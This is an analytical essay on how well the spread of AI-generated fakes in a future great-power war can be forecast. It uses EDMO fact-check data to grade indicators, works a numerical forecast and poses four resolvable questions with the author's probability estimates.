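The decision analyst Ronald Howard checked definitions by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the future but will not interpret questions. "Will deepfakes be a serious problem in the next war?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "serious" means. The choice of source matters as much as the wording. Between February and March 2026, EDMO's AI share rose by three points, while the share of claims involving AI in ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* fell from 35% (278 of 802) to 30% (153 of 504), although the March count may be incomplete.

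A data series must start before the war to give the forecaster a base rate. One that starts after the first strike can describe the war, but there are no earlier figures to compare it with. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people predict badly when they reason from the details of one case and ignore how similar cases turned out. Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts from 284 experts over two decades, found that simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than most of them.

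Wars also stop people from collecting data. Data are "missing not at random" when the reason they are missing is related to their values. Iran's internet shutdown and the withheld satellite images are examples, because both left gaps where the fighting was heaviest. A company can also close a source in peacetime. In August 2024, less than three months before the US election, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track how posts spread. The safest sources are outside the war zone and don't depend on a platform continuing to provide access. EDMO meets both conditions for most wars, and its *Monthly Report no. 5 is out* (2026) shows that the series was still appearing on 19 November.

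A stable cause matters because a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another. The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 that people change their behaviour when the rules change. For example, RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on marking AI output and labelling deepfakes took effect on 2 August, so earlier audits measured platforms and generators under different incentives. Causes are also less likely to stay stable over longer periods. In Tetlock's data, expert accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away, and a war between great powers may be further off than that.

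### Eleven indicators graded

In the table, "direction only" means that a forecaster can reasonably say whether the indicator will rise or fall but not by how much.

| Indicator | Weakest test | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of EDMO's fact-checks in the first full month | Stable cause | Forecastable | Monthly counts go back to 2023 and cover the start of several conflicts, though the range is wide |
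| AI share of Community Notes | Source keeps publishing | Direction only | Anyone can recount the notes with a fixed word list, but there is one wartime case and X can withdraw the data |
| Deepfake of a leader announcing surrender | Earlier series | Forecastable | It either appears or doesn't, and fact-checkers would report it |
| Days until a platform announces a new rule | Definition | Forecastable | Companies publicise such rules, and did so within a week in three of four wars |
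| Share of AI posts that platforms label | Stable cause | Direction only | New laws should raise it, but there have been only two comparable audits |
| Detector accuracy on new generators | Stable cause | Direction only | It usually falls, by anything from almost nothing to total failure |
| Time to debunk a fake | Definition | Direction only | It lengthens when footage is scarce, but nobody dates first appearances consistently |
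| Internet traffic in the war zone | Stable cause | Forecastable | Cloudflare measures it from outside, although it depends on the kind of war |
| Total views of fakes | Definition | Not forecastable | Platforms count views differently, and a few posts can make up most of the total |
| Trust in news | Source publishes in time | Forecastable | The yearly average barely moves |
| Effect on military or political decisions | Definition | Not forecastable | Nobody can observe what would have happened without the fake |

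The grades show how easily each indicator can be forecast, not how important it is. Trust in news is easy to forecast because it hardly changes from year to year, but that also makes it a poor gauge of a war's effects. The most important indicator, the effect of fakes on decisions, is also the hardest to forecast.

Hungary's election of April 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether AI-generated content affected an outcome. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used such content extensively and lost. EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* judges that AI-driven manipulation was only partly successful in swaying opinion, partly because 90% of respondents in a survey found the use of such tools in politics entirely unacceptable. But people who disapprove of a technique can still be influenced by it, and the same analysis notes that Orbán faced a genuine challenger for the first time. If he had won, many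 observers would have credited the AI-generated content. Fülöp and Teczár (2026), in *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, warn against inferring from a loss that disinformation doesn't work, or from a win that it does. A war leader's decision is even harder to explain, because the relevant records may stay secret for decades.

Some grades could improve before a war starts. Part of the data on time to debunk already exists. ImageWhisperer draws on ClaimReview, a format fact-checkers use to describe their articles for search engines. ClaimReview has fields for the date of the claim and the date of the review, but many newsrooms leave the claim date blank. If a few dozen filled it in for every item, a researcher could calculate the median delay each month and see how it changed when fighting began. Labelling would become easier to forecast if someone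 repeated Indicator's test every quarter with the same tools and the same number of posts.

### A worked forecast of the AI share

The simplest forecast for a monthly figure is that it will not change. Forecasters call this the naive forecast and use it as a benchmark for more elaborate methods. Here it predicts that the AI share in the month a war begins, or in its first full month, will equal the share in the month before. The error is the actual share minus the forecast, in percentage points.

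| Conflict | Month before | War month | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, May 2025 | ≈6% | 6.3% (110 of 1,760) | ≈0 |
| June 2025 Iran–Israel war | 6.3% (110 of 1,760) | 9.8% (147 of 1,502) | +3.5 |
| 2026 Iran war | 16.8% (211 of 1,253) | 20.0% (338 of 1,690) | +3.2 |

The naive forecast was too low in both wars with Iran, by 3.3 points on average. This is weak evidence of an effect of war, because the share moved almost as much, by about 2.7 points a month up or down, in ten other months between July 2025 and July 2026. EDMO's figures give the change for eight of those months: zero in July and August 2025, two points each in November and December, four in January, three in February, four in June and three in July 2026. The share also fell by about nine points over April and May together, and RTP's *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026) confirms a decline across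 those months.

The share also behaved differently after each war, which makes a single "war effect" doubtful. It was still 10% in July 2025 (The Portugal News, 2025) and in August (Donn, *Portugal "target of Russian disinformation on August wildfires"*), but the rise of March 2026 disappeared within two months.

The India–Pakistan fighting is the counterexample. EDMO's *Ukraine, Gaza and elections* (2025) lists false content about Kashmir among the EU's four most widely circulated false stories that May, but the AI share stayed at April's level. EDMO saw no clear foreign or domestic interest in pushing particular narratives to Europeans, and thought most of the material was clickbait made from old or unrelated footage. The fighting also lasted only four days, and good video generators were scarcer then.

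With so few cases, the range has to come partly from the ordinary months. If *s* is the share in the last full month before the war, adding the average error of the two Iran wars gives a central forecast of about *s* + 3. The largest fall in an ordinary month was about five points, so the bottom of the range is five points below the central forecast, at *s* − 2. The top is *s* + 10, which adds four points for the largest ordinary rise and three more for better generators and a war zone with little authentic footage. For a war that followed a month like September 2026, when EDMO recorded 15%, the forecast for the first full month is 18%, with a range of 13% to 25%. The author estimates a chance of about 80% that the true figure would fall inside that range.

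A second calculation checks the result from a different direction. If *w* is the share of fact-checks about the war, *a* the AI share among those and *b* the AI share among all others:

AI share = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

| Case | *w* | *a* | *b* | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Middle | 40% | 23% | 15% | 18% |
| High | 50% | 35% | 15% | 25% |

The middle row combines the war's share of fact-checks in March 2026 and its estimated AI share with September's overall level. The low row uses May 2026's weak AI share for other subjects. The high row assumes half of all fact-checks concern the war and that AI's share of those is about ten points above the highest estimate for the 2026 Iran war. The two methods agree closely, but they share much of their data, so the agreement mainly shows that the range doesn't require implausible assumptions.

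Although the range is 12 points wide, it excludes a return to 2023 levels. It also excludes a war in which most false content is AI-made, unless fact-checkers fail to recognise that content. With a range this wide, a two-point rise is probably not evidence of a wartime surge.

The rule has not passed an independent test. Both Iran wars fall inside its range, but the range was partly based on them. The rule predicts 33% to 45% for March 2026 when applied to ImageWhisperer's February figure, above the recorded 30%. It should therefore be used only with EDMO's series.

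Because of publication delays, a forecaster may not have the latest month's figures when a war starts. EDMO published its February 2026 figures on 16 March, more than two weeks after the first strikes on Iran on 28 February. The newest figure available on the day of the strikes was January's 20%, and a forecast of no change from it would have been almost exactly right, by luck. Someone forecasting on the first day of a war should use the latest published month and widen the range by one or two percentage points at each end.

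### What would break the forecast

The calculation assumes that roughly the same newsrooms keep answering the same questions. Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) reports that 30 organisations contributed in July 2026, against 35 in September. A change of that size adds some noise, but a funding crisis could do more damage. Nyariki's *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (2025), a newsletter of the International Fact-Checking Network, announced grants to help fact-checkers through changes in their funding. If half of EDMO's contributors closed, the purely statistical error on a 15% share would grow only from about 0.9 to 1.3 points. The change in the mix of contributors would be a larger problem, because news agencies and public broadcasters would probably outlast small specialist sites and may choose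 different fakes to check.

EDMO's count would also depend on where the war was fought. Three of September's 35 contributors are in the Baltic states: 15min in Lithuania, Re:Baltica in Latvia and Delfi in Estonia. A Russian attack there could silence the newsrooms best placed to check the fighting, while the rest of the network went on publishing. A war over Taiwan would be unlikely to disrupt the count directly, but because EDMO's network is European, the count would include only the fakes that reached Europeans.

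An internet shutdown in the war zone would raise AI's share of fact-checks. If AI's share of war claims rose by the five to ten points estimated earlier, and war claims made up two-fifths of all fact-checks, the overall share would rise by two to four points. Better generators could lower the recorded share by producing fakes that nobody identifies as AI-made. Compulsory watermarks could raise it without any increase in fakes, since fact-checkers would recognise more of them. None of these changes is likely to be visible in the figure itself.

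EDMO could also redefine the series. Because EDMO now reports on more countries, a question should specify the AI share for the EU and Norway. It should also refer to the first full month, since EDMO (2026) had counted only 44 articles on the Iran war by May 2026.

### Four questions for the next war

These questions apply if Reuters, AP and AFP all report, before the end of 2030, that on seven consecutive days Chinese forces have fought Taiwanese or US forces, or Russian forces have fought a NATO member's forces. The first of those days is day one. If no such war occurs, the questions are void. Networks count as closed if Cloudflare's data show internet traffic in the attacked territory below half its previous level for at least a week in the first 30 days, and as open otherwise. All the probabilities are the author's estimates.

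| Question | Source that settles it | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the AI share in the first full calendar month be at least three points above that of the last full month before the war? | EDMO's monthly reports, using the article counts for the EU and Norway | 40% | 60% |
| Within 30 days, will a fact-checker identify as AI-made a video or recording of a warring country's head of state or government announcing surrender? | AFP's fact-checking site | 75% | 75% |
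| Within 14 days, will Meta, X, TikTok or YouTube announce a new rule specifically on AI-made content about war? | The company's website or an official account | 45% | 45% |
| Within 30 days, will a fact-checker report that people wrongly called authentic footage of the war AI-made? | AFP's fact-checking site or BBC Verify | 95% | 85% |

Both Iran wars would have narrowly passed the three-point threshold, while the India–Pakistan fighting would have missed it. Two of the ten other months, January and June 2026, would also have passed. That record supports a roughly even chance, and the gap between the two columns reflects the likely effect of a shutdown.

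A forecaster on day one will not know which column applies. If *c* is the probability that networks close, the overall forecast is:

*P*(yes) = *c* × *P*(yes if closed) + (1 − *c*) × *P*(yes if open)

With the earlier estimate of a 70% chance of closure for an invasion of Taiwan, the forecast for the first question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. With a 15% chance of closure for a Russian attack on NATO, it is 43%. Better evidence about the cables would move the forecast by at most 20 points, however well the forecaster understood synthetic media.

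The base rate for the surrender question is poor. Among the four wars, the well-known case of a fake surrender is the Zelensky deepfake of March 2022. In the wars with Iran, the popular rumours were instead that Netanyahu had fled to Greece (2025) and that he and Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, were dead or badly hurt (2026). EDMO reports that people used AI to fake proof of the 2026 claims. A fake surrender makes most sense when an invading army is trying to break resistance on the ground, as Russia was in Ukraine and as China would be in Taiwan. Lack of skill limited such fakes in 2022 but no longer does, so the estimate is three times the base rate. It would be higher if AFP did not also have to find the fake, show that AI made it, and publish within a month. The chance that such a fake would cause an actual surrender is below 5%.

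The third question is narrower than whether a platform will announce any wartime measure, which is about 90% likely in the first week. Across the four wars, only X's payment rule of March 2026 would have counted. Two of the other wars began before AI video was cheap to make, so the chance today is probably higher than 25%. But X and TikTok already have rules covering fake war footage and may see no need to announce more. Iran was already offline when X acted, so there is little reason to give open and closed wars different figures.

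People will almost certainly call authentic footage fake if they can post freely. EDMO described the Netanyahu rumour as "reverse disinformation" because people shared real footage of him and called it AI-generated. EDMO also reported a case outside war, in May 2025, when people used an AI image as supposed proof that the media had invented the Syrian man who overpowered a knife attacker in Hamburg. The probability is lower for a closed war because fact-checkers would see less authentic footage and might be unable to confirm it within a month.

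Forecasters can test their accuracy before a war starts. EDMO will publish its AI share for December 2026 in early 2027. The author gives an 85% chance that it will be between 11% and 20%, its range since January. If the share falls outside that range, the forecast range for the first month of a war is probably too narrow as well.
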